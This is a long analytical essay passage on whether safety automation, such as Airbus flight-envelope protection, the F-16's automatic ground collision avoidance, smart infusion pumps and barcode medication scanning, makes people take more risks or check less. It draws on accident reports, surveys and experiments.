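The trade news site FlightGlobal, reporting the preliminary findings, put the check at "just 3,000ft", the altitude at which the aircraft flew level. *Hands across the sea* (David and Sartorius, 2011) gives about 4,000 feet, the altitude at which it began to slow down. The two flight levels are compatible if the manual sets a normal altitude and a lower minimum. On either figure, the crew were thousands of feet too low. The aircraft fell at about 150 feet per second from the highest point of its last climb, so another 10,000 feet would have given them roughly another minute. It is uncertain whether they would have used that time to fix the trim, since the recordings show that they did not understand what the aircraft was doing.

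#### Why they waited

David and Sartorius, who worked at the BEA, write that the crew were "demonstrating - rather than checking" the protections, and that they waited for them "somewhat passively". A check is only useful if the system might fail, so whoever runs it has to prepare for failure. The crew left out those preparations (the height, the calculated speeds and the agreed way to stop). In the first section's terms, they dropped safeguards, and they stopped watching the speed because they expected the system to work.

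Other factors pushed the crew towards a low altitude. A controller had refused their request to maneuver in general airspace because they had not filed for a test flight, and they improvised the rest of the flight. The captain had said he might do the slow flight later or skip it, but he changed his mind once the aircraft came out of the clouds. The two XL Airways pilots had started travelling at 5:30 that morning. None of the three pilots had trained specifically for check flights, and Airbus published no procedure that airlines could use for them.

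There is strong evidence that the crew relied on the protections, because it is hard to explain otherwise why three experienced pilots let the speed fall 24 knots below the lowest normal setting. It is much less clear that the protections made the flight more dangerous than it would have been in an older aircraft, because crews of those aircraft also fly slowly to check stall warnings. Two years after the accident, European regulators published a bulletin on functional check flights.

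At Habsheim the flight envelope protection worked as guaranteed, but the guarantee did not cover flying into trees. At Perpignan the system assumed that two sensors would not fail in the same way at the same time, and this assumption failed because a single rinse had let water into both. Software reused outside its original setting has also failed because an assumption behind its guarantee no longer held.

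### Hard limits and limits a pilot can override

The A320 has a hard limit on its angle of attack, which the pilot cannot exceed however hard he pulls. Boeing chose soft limits for its fly-by-wire 777. The control column gets heavier as the aircraft approaches the limit, but a pilot who pulls hard enough can exceed it.

The main argument for hard limits is that they help pilots in emergencies. A pilot about to fly into a mountain needs the steepest climb the aircraft can manage. With a soft limit he has to find the edge of the stall himself, perhaps by easing off whenever the stall warning sounds, and he may pull too little or too much. With a hard limit he can pull the stick all the way back and hold it there. Airbus describes this as letting the pilot "stand on the protection", and tunes the system to give him maximum performance when he needs it. Some fighters go further and fly the recovery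 automatically.

A soft limit is better when the computers are wrong, because pilots can override it by pulling harder. If two sensors jammed at a high angle of attack instead of a low one, the A320's software would respond as if a stall were near and lower the nose. According to the BEA's Habsheim report, the crew cannot deactivate this mode, so pulling back would not stop the descent. Pilots who recognised the fault could recover only by forcing the computers into a different control mode.

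Neither accident settles the argument. At Habsheim the angle of attack stayed below the hard limit, so a soft limit at the same angle would not have changed the flight. The commission calculated that pulling back earlier or faster would have increased both the angle and the drag, and that the aircraft would still not have cleared the trees unless the captain had applied power sooner. The limit may have prevented a worse crash, since the captain had the stick fully back by the end, but the aircraft reached the trees too soon to be sure.

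At Perpignan, a soft limit based on the two jammed sensors would also have failed. The stall warning sounded because it also used the third sensor. This suggests that a protection needs a backup that relies on different information. The crew could have provided such a backup by comparing their speed with the calculated minimum.

Simulator experiments can favor either design, depending on what the pilots face. Hard limits should do well if every run is an escape from terrain with working sensors, but soft limits should look better if some runs include a false reading. A fair comparison would need to weight these situations by how often airline crews meet them, and terrain emergencies and matching sensor failures are both rare.

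### The benefit on ordinary flights

The protections have also activated on flights where nobody was testing them. In one case the BEA investigated, an A321's engines were at idle while both pilots were looking outside for another aircraft. The speed fell to 177 knots, 26 knots below the autothrust's minimum, before the protection disconnected the autopilot and took over.

In another case, an A318 on an instrument approach followed a false radio beam that sent it steeply upwards. According to BEA (2021), its nose reached 30°, and its angle of attack reached 16° for one second, one degree above the maximum. A heavy aircraft takes time to respond, so it can briefly exceed even a "hard" limit. The speed fell to 96 knots and the protection triggered a second time during the climb, but FlightGlobal reports that none of the 119 people on board was hurt.

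Not every activation of envelope protection prevents an accident. An Air France A320 approaching Tel Aviv in 2012 slowed to 122 knots, 16 below its approach speed, and the automatic full thrust engaged. The pilot had selected full power himself about two seconds earlier. Many crews whose aircraft lack envelope protection would also recover after a stall warning.

In the Tel Aviv incident, the crew thought that the automation would keep the speed up and did not monitor it, AeroInside reports. British investigators gave a similar explanation for an A320 that slowed too much on approach. They said crews are used to the autothrust's speed protection and may expect it to hold the target speed even in a mode that does not do so, according to FlightGlobal. In these cases the autothrust encouraged inattention to speed, but the stall protection still makes a stall unlikely as long as the sensors work.

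The size of the benefit from envelope protection is hard to measure from accident rates, because airliners that have it are also newer, with better engines, displays and terrain warnings, and airlines may use them on different routes. A lower accident rate would reflect all of these differences, and it would not show how much of the potential benefit pilots had lost by taking larger risks.

The break-even formula can show how much harm unusual flights like these would have to do to outweigh the benefit of the protections. Suppose that one flight in 10,000 is a demonstration or an improvised check, that such a flight is ordinarily ten times as dangerous as a normal one, and that trust in the protections multiplies that danger by fifty. If pilots behave as before on all other flights, the average risk from everything except stalls rises by about 5% (0.0001 × 10 × 49 = 0.049). A perfect protection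 would still reduce accidents overall if stalls had caused more than about 5% as many accidents as all other hazards together. These inputs are invented and deliberately pessimistic about the unusual flights. The result would change if trust in the protections made pilots even slightly less careful on ordinary flights, which make up almost all flying. A 5% rise in risk on those flights would do as much harm as the fiftyfold rise on the unusual ones.

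## Collision avoidance in the F-16 and safety equipment in light aircraft

The US Air Force's F-16 has an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), which takes the controls when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, pulls it clear and returns control to the pilot. Like the Airbus protections, it can overrule the pilot, but it does so only in the last moments before a crash would become unavoidable, so a pilot gains little on an ordinary flight by trusting it. Much of the safety equipment in light aircraft works throughout the flight, and pilots can use some of it to fly closer to danger.

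### How the F-16 system works

Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, too busy to notice, or unconscious from the force of a hard turn. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2014) report in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* that a Defense Department analysis of 2005–06 found the rate of these crashes unchanged, although the services had added numerous ground warning systems. Pilots switched off warnings that sounded needlessly, and a warning cannot help a pilot who has passed out. These are simpler explanations than risk homeostasis, which would also predict the result.

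Auto-GCAS locates the aircraft on a digital map of the terrain, projects its path forward and compares that path with the height of the ground nearby. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at about 5 g, or five times normal gravity, until the aircraft is clear.

The engineers ranked three rules: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions came last because pilots can switch the system off, and probably soon would have if it had interrupted their missions. To find out when an automatic recovery would annoy pilots, test pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up by hand at the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to.

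The tests showed that pilots accept an automatic recovery if it is forceful and starts no more than about 1.5 seconds before the last moment when it could still clear the ground. At 450 knots an aircraft covers about 1,100 feet in that time. This margin has to cover any errors in the map, the aircraft's position and the predicted recovery. Earlier research had shown that even an alert pilot needs at least 2 seconds to respond properly to a warning. A useful warning would therefore always come earlier than pilots would accept, so the engineers concluded that the aircraft had to fly the recovery itself.

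Crews in one test program flew 141 hours and made about 1,600 automatic recoveries, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The Air Force brought the collision avoidance system into its F-16 fleet in September 2014.

### Lives saved

ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021) includes an Air Force speaker's 2017 slides, which list four confirmed "saves" by the F-16's collision avoidance system. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives a later count of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* has the highest count, from the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli branch, who credited the system with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. Pilots presumably outnumber aircraft because some F-16s have two seats. Lockheed Martin sells the system, but its count is only one higher than the laboratory's on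 each measure.

Before the system entered service, DefenceTalk reported a forecast that it would save 14 aircraft and 10 people over the rest of the F-16's life. By the count so far, it has saved nearly 14 aircraft and more than 10 people.

One of the saved pilots was a student who lost consciousness in a rapid descent. His instructor told Air Combat Command that he could not tell at first whether the student or the system had righted the aircraft. They later learned that it was the system from the recording of the head-up display, which projects flight information onto a glass screen in front of the pilot. The student could not have been taking extra risks in reliance on the system while he was unconscious.

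The number of saves is a poor guide to whether other pilots were taking larger risks. If trust in Auto-GCAS led pilots to fly lower, some would get into trouble they would otherwise have avoided, and the system would rescue most of them, which would raise the number of saves. To find the net benefit, analysts would need the rate of fatal crashes of all kinds per flight hour before and after 2014, adjusted for changes in what the squadrons were doing.

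The break-even formula shows how much riskier the rest of flying would have to become to cancel the gain. The laboratory says the system can prevent 98% of crashes into terrain. Using Weber's shares, and assuming that carelessness does not affect the remaining 2%:

| Outcome | Share from flight into terrain | Rise in all other danger that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot deaths | 75% | about 290% |
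| Aircraft losses | 26% | about 34% |

The benefit is very hard to undo when measured in lives, but less secure when measured in aircraft, because engine failures and other causes destroy many aircraft whose pilots eject safely.

Flying lower mostly adds to the danger that the system covers. If pilots got onto a collision course with the ground twice as often, crashes into terrain would rise from 2% of their old number to 4%. Pilots would have to do so fifty times as often for crashes to return to their old number.

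This reasoning fails if the system works less well for a pilot who relies on it. The 98% figure is based on past crashes, whose pilots had no such system. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) note in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* that the system was designed on the assumption that pilots would fly as they did before they had it. A pilot who deliberately skims a ridge, expecting the system to save him, may put the aircraft into situations that are rare among those crashes. He is also unprotected if he has switched the system off and forgotten.

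### Whether pilots fly differently

Pilots at first distrusted Auto-GCAS. The Air Force slides describe their "fierce resistance", and some decision-makers believed that good pilots don't crash. In *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, Koltai, Ho and colleagues used questionnaires, interviews and observation to study 15 test pilots who had flown the system before it entered service.

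Three of the 15 said that having the system would change the way they fly, and one said that he flew lower "more comfortably" with it. Some pilots, however, said that their colleagues would benefit from it but that they would not need it themselves. Pilots who think this have little reason to fly differently because of the system. Eleven also marked on a graph how their trust compared with what the system could do. Their marks showed that they trusted it too little at first, and still slightly too little by the end.

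The pilots disagreed about chevrons, two arrowheads that appear at the sides of the head-up display when the system detects a possible collision. They move towards each other as the ground gets nearer, and when they meet, the aircraft pulls up. Chevrons let the pilot anticipate the maneuver and make his own recovery first. They also show how much room is left, which a pilot could use to fly closer to the terrain than he would dare by eye.

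Most pilots who test aircraft during development wanted the chevrons off by default, while most who test aircraft for use in service wanted them on. Koltai and colleagues thought that the culture of fighter flying, in which pilots use every tool to gain an advantage, made misuse plausible.

Test pilots are unusual, and these had worked on the system. The evidence from ordinary squadrons is as follows:

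- In a survey of 142 operational F-16 pilots, only about 12% had experienced an activation, so most were judging a system that they had never felt act.
- Richardson, Truong and Choi (2019), in *Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors*, also analysed survey answers from 142 operational pilots. Those who found the system more useful reported using it more.
- Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, interviewed pilots in the first year of a field study. Most trusted the system about as much as it deserved. The researchers had not anticipated one finding, that the cue announcing a recovery could change how pilots fly on operations.
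- When researchers compared novice with experienced pilots, the novices reported more potential for complacency.

The novices' answers matter because novices will spend their whole careers with the system, while the experienced pilots learned to fly without it. But both groups were describing their own behavior, and a pilot may not notice that he has started to fly 50 feet lower, or may not want to tell an Air Force researcher. Three out of 15 test pilots is also too few to estimate how common the response is in squadrons.

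Altitude records would be better evidence. Koltai and colleagues proposed having some pilots fly a simulator with the chevrons and others without, then comparing the changes in how low they fly. If squadrons received the system at different times, analysts could also use flight recordings to compare those that had it with those still waiting, as economists did with state seat-belt laws. Commanders set minimum altitudes for training, though, so a lower average might reflect a change of orders.

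In the interviews and surveys, the only support for risk compensation in the F-16 is a few pilots' statements and a plausible worry about the chevrons. The saves are better documented, and nothing in pilots' reported attitudes suggests that they take enough extra risk to offset those saves.

### Weather displays and digital cockpits

Hedlund's last condition, control, holds more strongly for private pilots than for military or airline pilots, because private pilots choose their own routes and decide for themselves whether the weather is good enough to fly.

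A weather display in a light aircraft shows radar images sent up from the ground. A pilot can use it to turn back well before reaching a line of storms, or to pick a gap between two storms and fly through. Flying through the gap is dangerous because the image is some minutes old when it arrives, and the gap may have closed. A simulator experiment can separate the two uses by giving pilots the same storm with and without the display and measuring how close they fly to it. The average distance would not be enough, because a display that kept most pilots farther away but drew a few into the storm could still cause deaths.

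Digital cockpits replace a panel of dials with screens that combine flight instruments, maps and engine data. In 2010 the NTSB compared light aircraft that had these screens with conventional aircraft of similar size and performance. The aircraft with screens had about twice the rate of fatal accidents, according to *Children of the Magenta Line* (2026), a press release from AviatorDB, a company that analyses aviation records. If the screens caused that difference, they did more harm than good, even though they gave pilots better information.

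Comparing aircraft of similar size does not control for the trips people make in them. An owner who pays for digital screens may want them for long journeys in poor weather, while flying schools do many short flights near their own airfield in safe conditions. Unfamiliar screens may also have confused some pilots, which is a training problem rather than a greater appetite for risk. The comparison therefore gives good reason to doubt that the screens made flying much safer, but it is only weak evidence that they made pilots bolder.

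The company also reports that automation featured in 8.6% of pilots' confidential safety reports to NASA in 2015 and 11.2% in 2024, but that share would rise somewhat simply because more aircraft have automation. Over roughly the same period, the fatal accident rate in general aviation (private and other non-airline flying) fell, reaching a record low of 0.65 per 100,000 flight hours in 2023.

AVweb's *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents* reports that a US general aviation safety committee believes equipment that makes pilots more aware of their surroundings has helped reduce collisions with the ground, but that automation now contributes to some of them. Some light-aircraft autopilots have no terrain information, so while holding a set altitude they will fly level into a rising hillside. They can also hide a growing problem, such as ice on the wings, by correcting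 for its effects without the pilot noticing.

The committee also studied 41 collisions with the ground. In 11 of them, a pilot flying by sight had continued into cloud or poor visibility, and all 11 were fatal. Six of these pilots had the qualification to fly on instruments, so a lack of training does not fully explain why the 11 continued.

### Parachutes and automatic landing

Cirrus builds light aircraft with a parachute that lowers the whole aircraft to the ground. AviatorDB relays figures from the Cirrus owners' association, which by March 2026 credited the parachute with saving 291 lives in 145 deployments. About 30% of the deployments followed a loss of control rather than a mechanical failure. The association also estimates that 125 people have died in accidents where the parachute was available but nobody used it.

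Those 125 deaths could still involve over-reliance, because a pilot decides separately whether to take off and when to use the parachute. Having a parachute may tempt him to accept worse weather, but in an emergency he may still try to save the aircraft until he is too low for the parachute to open.

Training pilots to pull the handle early addresses only the second decision. If it works, more flights end under a parachute and fewer end in deaths, even if pilots set off in the same weather as before. So a fall in fatal accidents after such training would show that pilots had been using the parachute too late, but it would not show whether the parachute had made them bolder. To find that out, researchers would have to count every emergency, including those that ended safely under a parachute, and compare the rate per flight hour with that of similar aircraft flown for similar purposes.

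A parachute is of little use to a pilot who wants to fly closer to a storm or a hill, because it gives him no information as he approaches and landing under it usually wrecks the aircraft. The F-16 system without chevrons is similar, because it gives a pilot who wants to fly low no information until it takes control of the aircraft. The chevrons continuously show him his margin, so he can use most of it without triggering a recovery.

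| Equipment | What it shows the pilot before an emergency | Cost of using it | Does it help him go closer to danger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-GCAS, chevrons off | Nothing | A violent pull-up and a spoiled maneuver | Barely |
| Auto-GCAS, chevrons on | How close he is to an automatic recovery | None until the chevrons meet | Yes |
| Weather display | Where the storms recently were | None | Yes |
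| Aircraft parachute | Nothing | Usually the aircraft | No, but it may affect the decision to fly |

The last column is a prediction based on how each device works, and only flight records or experiments can test it. It implies that a small change to the display, with no change to the recovery software, can lead pilots to use a last-resort system to take risks.

Automatic landing is a newer last resort. Garmin's Autoland chooses an airport and lands there if a passenger presses a button or the system detects that the pilot has stopped responding. AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft* reports that it was first certified in 2020 and that more than 2,500 aircraft now have it. Autoland does not help a pilot who wants to fly nearer to a thunderstorm, but it might persuade an ageing pilot with a weak heart to keep flying for another year, or his family to go with him. The extra risk would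 then come from flights that would not otherwise have taken place, so a study of how pilots handle the aircraft would miss it.

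## Smart infusion pumps and barcode medication checks

A nurse who skips a safety check saves time but puts the patient at risk, whereas a private pilot who trusts his weather display too much usually puts himself at risk too. Smart infusion pumps and barcode scanners now do part of a nurse's checking. An infusion pump delivers a drug into a vein at a set rate. A smart pump also stores a drug library, which lists drugs with the hospital's dose limits, and shows an alert if the nurse programs a dose outside those limits. In barcode medication administration, the nurse scans the drug's label and the patient's wristband, and a computer compares both with the doctor's order.

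Both are common in US hospitals. Franklin (2016), in *‘Smart’ intravenous pumps*, cites a survey in which 68% of hospitals had smart pumps in 2011. The share that scanned barcodes at the bedside rose from 1.5% in 2002 to 92.6% in 2016, according to *The Impact of Technology on Safe Medicines Use and Pharmacy Practice*.

### What each device checks

Suppose that a doctor orders a blood thinner at 12 units per kilogram of body weight per hour, and that the hospital's drug library allows anything from 5 to 25. The dose goes through these steps before it reaches the patient:

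| Step | What someone or something checks | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor enters the order | Prescribing software looks for known problems, such as two drugs that interact | Errors for which the software has no rule |
| The pharmacy reviews and packs the drug | A pharmacist judges the order, and in many hospitals a scan compares the package with it | Anything the pharmacist overlooks |
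| The nurse scans the drug and the wristband | A computer compares the patient, drug, dose, route and time with the order | A wrong order |
| The nurse programs the pump | The pump compares the dose with the library's limits | A wrong dose within the limits |

The pump shows an alert if the nurse types 120 instead of 12, but not if she types 21, because 21 is within the limits and the pump does not normally have the order to compare it with. Hospitals usually set some limits that a nurse can override and others that she can't.

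The pump can also catch some of the doctor's mistakes. If he had ordered 120 and the nurse had copied it correctly, the same alert would appear. Franklin notes that smart pumps may help prevent prescribing errors of this kind. A barcode scan can't catch them, because the computer treats the order as correct. An order for the wrong drug at a normal dose passes both checks.

Smart pumps therefore can't detect most of what can harm a patient on a drip. Nuckols, Bower and colleagues reviewed intensive-care records to see how often preventable drug injuries matched what the pumps could detect. The pumps in their two hospitals alerted staff only to duplicate infusions and to continuous doses outside the hospital's range. Patients can also be hurt when a doctor chooses the wrong drug or nobody notices a bad reaction. If one preventable injury in twenty comes from an error the pump detects, then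 by the break-even formula, a rise of about 5% in the other injuries would cancel the benefit of a pump that prevented every injury of that kind.

### Bypassing the pump's limits

In 2005 Rothschild and colleagues published a controlled trial of smart pumps in heart-surgery patients. They compared periods when the pumps' dose limits and alerts were on with periods when they were off, and found no measurable effect on the rate of serious medication errors. They attributed this partly to nurses often bypassing the drug library, so the trial isn't evidence of how well the limits would work if nurses always used them.

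How consistently nurses use smart pumps and their libraries varies widely between hospitals. For *The frequency of intravenous medication administration errors related to smart infusion pumps* (2017), Schnock and colleagues sent observers to ten US hospitals to compare 1,164 infusions with the doctors' orders and the hospitals' own rules. Franklin reports that the share of infusions given without the smart pump, or with its library bypassed, ranged from 0% to 38% across the hospitals.

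Those infusions had no automatic check on the dose. If nurses at a hospital bypass the check 38% of the time, and the bypassed infusions are as error-prone as the rest, the pumps can stop at most 62% of the errors they cover. In the first section's example, with 2 covered and 8 uncovered accidents, a rise of about 15% in uncovered risk would then cancel the benefit, down from 25%.

Schnock and colleagues found at least one error in 60% of infusions, but they counted breaches of hospital rules as well as wrong drugs and doses. One such breach was a discontinued infusion that was still attached to the pump after a nurse had disconnected the patient. They judged only five of the 1,691 errors potentially harmful, which is about 0.4% of infusions. These were two wrong rates, two omitted drugs and one expired drug.

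English hospitals had a similar pattern. Lyons, Furniss, Blandford and colleagues (2018), in *Errors and discrepancies in the administration of intravenous infusions*, observed 2,008 infusions in 16 hospital trusts, the organisations that run public hospitals. They found errors in 11.5% of infusions and potentially harmful errors in 1.1%. The 11.5% is far below the American 60% at least partly because they separately counted departures with little potential for harm as "discrepancies", which they found in 53% of infusions.

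AHRQ PSNet's summary for clinicians, *Errors and discrepancies in the administration of intravenous infusions* (2018), reports that smart pumps did not appear to protect against errors in the English study. This is weak evidence against them, because only 11 of the 16 trusts had smart pumps and nurses used a drug library for only 356 of the infusions. The American study can't show whether smart pumps protect against errors either, because all ten of its hospitals had them, which left no comparison group. The observers could also check only what was visible in a running infusion, so they would have missed a bag mixed at the wrong strength but labelled with the right one.

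Harmful errors are so rare that measuring the benefit of smart pumps would take a very large study. If 0.4% of infusions without smart pumps had a potentially harmful error, researchers would need to observe more than 10,000 infusions in each group to have a good chance of detecting that the pumps halved the rate. Franklin concludes that there is no conclusive evidence that smart pumps prevent medication errors and injuries.

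One improvement is to send the order directly to the pump, so that the nurse doesn't have to type it in and can't enter 21 instead of 12. HospiMedica's *Majority of IV Infusion Errors Linked to Clinical Practice* describes how the nurse then checks the drug, rate, volume and concentration on the pump's screen and accepts them. Skog and colleagues (2022) studied hospitals before and after they introduced this system. Administration errors fell by 16%, and errors with high-risk drugs fell from 21 to 4, according to IVTeam's *Smart IV pumps and dose error reduction*. But the nurse's task becomes approving a number that is already on the screen, and an order that is wrong but within the limits will go through unless she questions it.

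### Workarounds at the barcode scanner

The evidence that barcodes reduce errors is better. Poon and colleagues (2010), in *Effect of bar-code technology on the safety of medication administration*, observed 14,041 doses at a teaching hospital that was introducing scanning. Not counting early or late doses, nurses made errors in 11.5% of doses on units without scanning and 6.8% on units with it, a relative reduction of 41%.

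The observers recorded what nurses did, so the 41% already reflects any carelessness in handling drugs that scanning may have caused. But an administration error is normally a departure from the order, so a nurse who correctly gives a dose that the doctor ordered by mistake has not made one. If scanning made nurses less likely to question orders, a study of this kind would not detect it.

Nurses also get around the scanner with practices that researchers call workarounds. *Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration* reports that Koppel and colleagues (2008) documented 15 types of workaround in barcode checks and 31 causes. Some nurses stuck copies of patients' wristband barcodes on the computer cart, and some scanned several patients' drugs in advance and carried them around together. If a nurse scans a sticker on a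 cart, the computer confirms that the drug belongs to the patient named on the sticker, who may not be the patient in the bed. The record then shows a completed check, so a manager who looks only at scanning rates would think the ward was following the procedure.

The causes are mostly practical. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* describes a barcode system that a hospital introduced on children's wards to enforce a second check. Staff had to replace the wristbands on admission, and the printers often didn't work. They also had to wheel the laptops from room to room, and colleagues took them for other tasks. Many drugs had unreadable barcodes, and spilled liquid medicines smeared the labels. A review of earlier studies, *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies* (2025), found similar obstacles, including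 missing barcodes, inflexible software and distractions on the ward.

None of this is risk compensation. A nurse who scans a sticker on a cart does so because she finds the scanner a nuisance, not because she feels protected by it, and she might do it even if she thought the scanner made no difference to safety. The same is probably true of most nurses who bypass a pump's drug library. These workarounds reduce the benefit of the guarantee, but the guarantee has not made the nurses bolder. By Hedlund's checklist, the response to a pump should depend on how closely the hospital supervises its nurses. The range from 0% to 38% fits that idea, but he did not have bypassing in mind.

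The relevant response is reliance on the device. A nurse uses it properly, it approves the dose, and she then stops asking whether the dose makes sense. Nurses are likely to bypass a fault-prone scanner more often, and rely on it less, than one that works smoothly. A hospital that fixes its printers and scanners may therefore solve the bypassing problem but make this reliance somewhat more likely.

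### The San Francisco overdose

In 2013 Pablo Garcia, a 16-year-old with a rare genetic disease, was in hospital at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), for a colonoscopy. His medicines for that evening included one tablet of Septra, a common antibiotic, but he received about 39. Robert Wachter, a senior doctor there, told UCSF (2015) that he had centred a book about computers in medicine on the case.

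The doctor entered the right number, but the order form was set to a dose per kilogram of body weight, so the computer multiplied the dose by the boy's weight. According to Wachter's account in the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* (2015), staff saw that the numbers were right and missed that the dosing variable was wrong. Alerts did not stop the order. Wachter argues in *The Overdose* (2015) that alerts are so common that doctors and pharmacists learn to ignore them.

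The order then went to the pharmacy's robot, which packed 38½ tablets in barcoded wrappers. When the robot was introduced, the hospital's chief executive called it "the first important step in eliminating the potential for human error", according to the blog Rough Type.

The nurse, Brooke Levitt, had worked at the hospital for ten months. WGBH's *When technology and patient care collide* (2016) recounts that the dose seemed like a lot to her. She thought of asking the head nurse, but decided not to because he or she was busy. When she scanned the first pill, the computer showed that the intended dose was indeed 39. She wondered whether the boy was in some kind of research program, then unwrapped the pills, which filled half a cup, and he swallowed them all. Hours later he had a seizure, but he recovered.

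The robot correctly packed what the order specified, and the scan correctly matched the package to the order. After the pharmacist approved the order, every automatic check relied on it being correct, so more scans would not have helped. Three checks that each miss one error in ten will together miss only one in a thousand if they fail independently, but if all three compare the dose with the same wrong order, they will all miss the error.

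If the drug had been an infusion, a smart pump might have caught the error, because its limits do not come from the order and 39 times a normal dose would be far outside them. The accident at Perpignan also suggested that a protection needs a backup that uses different information.

Anyone who dismissed an alert because there were too many of them was treating it as a nuisance. Levitt, by contrast, used the scanner as the hospital intended and relied on the result. She doubted the dose before the scan, and afterward she was looking for a reason why it might be right. Her account of her own thinking is more direct evidence of reliance on a device than most accidents provide.

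This still does not prove that the scan caused her to go ahead. In WGBH's account, she had decided not to ask the head nurse before she scanned anything. A new nurse on a busy ward might also have given a strange dose from a paper order. Wachter says, however, that a handwritten order would have listed only the drug, the number of pills and the frequency, so the multiplication would never have happened. In that sense, the computer system both introduced the dangerous dose and confirmed it, and only the confirmation is relevant to how people respond to a guarantee.

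### Experiments with wrong alerts

Unlike a single accident, an experiment can compare how the same people act with good advice, bad advice and none. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) made this comparison in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, with 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degrees. Each student prescribed drugs for nine imaginary patients on a simulated computer system. In every case, one drug on the list was dangerous for that patient and the others were safe.

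The students had three kinds of support, for three patients each:

- With *no alerts*, the researchers told the students that the computer was not checking for errors and advised them to use the drug reference.
- With *correct alerts*, the computer warned them about the dangerous drug and nothing else.
- With *wrong alerts*, it showed no warning for the dangerous drug and a false warning for a safe one.

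The researchers told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always check them against the drug reference on the same system.

| Support | Cases in which students missed the dangerous drug | Cases in which students left out a safe drug that the patient needed |
|---|---|---|
| No alerts | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct alerts | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong alerts | 77.8% | 64.3% |

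Correct alerts helped a lot, since students without them missed half of the dangerous drugs. But when the software failed to warn about a dangerous drug, students missed it 58% more often than when they had no software, even though they had the same drug reference in both cases and were clearly told to use it. The researchers call this automation bias, meaning that people use a computer's advice as a substitute for looking for information themselves. Interruptions and longer lists of drugs made no significant difference.

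The results can be put into the break-even framework. Let *q* be the share of dangerous drugs for which the software gives a correct alert. The share that the students miss overall is then

8.3% × *q* + 77.8% × (1 − *q*).

This is less than the 49.1% they missed without software if *q* is above about 41%. So software that catches most errors is still a large net benefit, even with this much reliance on it. At *q* = 90%, students would miss about 15%. Even if students missed every dangerous drug that the software missed, alerts would reduce the total missed if the software caught more than about 56%.

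That calculation leaves out the safe drugs that students refused because of false alerts, and those refusals can also hurt patients. It also assumes that reliance stays the same as the software improves. Lyell and colleagues cite research in which more accurate automation made people less likely to notice its failures. The worst-case figure sets an upper limit on how much this could increase missed errors.

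The experiment probably overstates how much a missing alert reduces attention. In the cases with wrong alerts, the software gave a false warning and also left out a true one. A student who has just dealt with one warning may think she has found the problem and stop looking, particularly if she has noticed that each list seems to contain exactly one dangerous drug. The researchers did not test the simpler failure, in which the software shows no warning at all. The nurse in San Francisco faced a different situation, because she received confirmation of a dose she already doubted.

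The students were also inexperienced, with only 5.8% having any training in electronic prescribing, and no real patient could be harmed. Lyell and colleagues therefore caution that the size of the effect in hospitals may differ. Experience may offer only partial protection. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists who believed the suggestions came from an AI.

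This experiment is much stronger evidence than the overdose that a device's approval makes people check less, because the researchers controlled which advice came with each case. The students had no obvious reason to want more risk for their imaginary patients. They behaved like people who assume a device has already done the checking, which is the lapse of attention described in the first section, not a trade of safety for something else. A clearer warning seems unlikely to solve the problem, since the students already had a clear one, and Lyell and colleagues report little success in earlier attempts to use training, prompts to verify, or practice with failing automation.

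### When a scan replaces a colleague

Hospitals can also drop a check on purpose. Many have a colleague verify a drug before a nurse gives it or a pharmacist sends it out. In *Facilitators and barriers in using barcode technology to ensure safe medication dispensing* (2026), pharmacists at a children's hospital said that scanning saved time, for example by replacing a colleague's manual double-check of the medication. They also felt that barcodes made their work safer and made them more confident that they had the right patient, drug and dose.

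This is a dropped safeguard in the first section's sense, and it may be a good decision. A scanner is probably better than a tired colleague at telling two similar packages apart, and the colleague can use the time for something else. But the colleague may also have noticed problems that the scan doesn't cover. A second pharmacist who picks up a packet to confirm the name might see that it contains 39 tablets. Whether that happens often enough to matter depends on how carefully people double-check, which the pharmacists' comments don't show.

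*It's Not Just a System Error* (2026), a study of nurses in Saudi hospitals, found that they trusted the technology but were aware of its limits. One nurse said of the requirement to scan, "It really protects against accidental dosing." Another said that scanning removes up to half of the errors in which a patient gets the wrong drug or a drug meant for someone else. Poon and colleagues measured a similar reduction, 41%, for a broader set of errors. The nurses stressed that technology should support clinical judgment, vigilance and teamwork, not replace them.

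The nurses' answers suggest that they trust scanning about as much as they should for the errors it covers. The answers are weaker evidence of how nurses behave, because a nurse who believes in vigilance may still be less vigilant after a scan confirms a dose. The medical students were explicitly told to check, and most still missed the dangerous drug when the software missed it.

Researchers could test this in a simulated ward. They would randomly assign nurses to work with or without scanning, include some orders that are wrong in ways a scanner can't detect, and count how many of those orders the nurses query. A third group could have a pump or pharmacy system with dose limits that don't depend on the order. The difference between the first two groups would show how much scanning reduces nurses' own checking, and the third would show how much of that reduction the independent limits offset.

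## Effort moving to what is measured in nursing homes and at the Texas City refinery

A hospital that lets a barcode scan replace a colleague's check makes a single decision, recorded in its rules. Managers can also weaken a safeguard gradually, by shifting staff time and money to whatever a score or certificate covers. The multitask model in the second section predicts this shift towards rewarded tasks. Nursing homes are a good place to look for it, because the US government began publishing part of their quality record in some states before others.

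### What nursing homes had to publish

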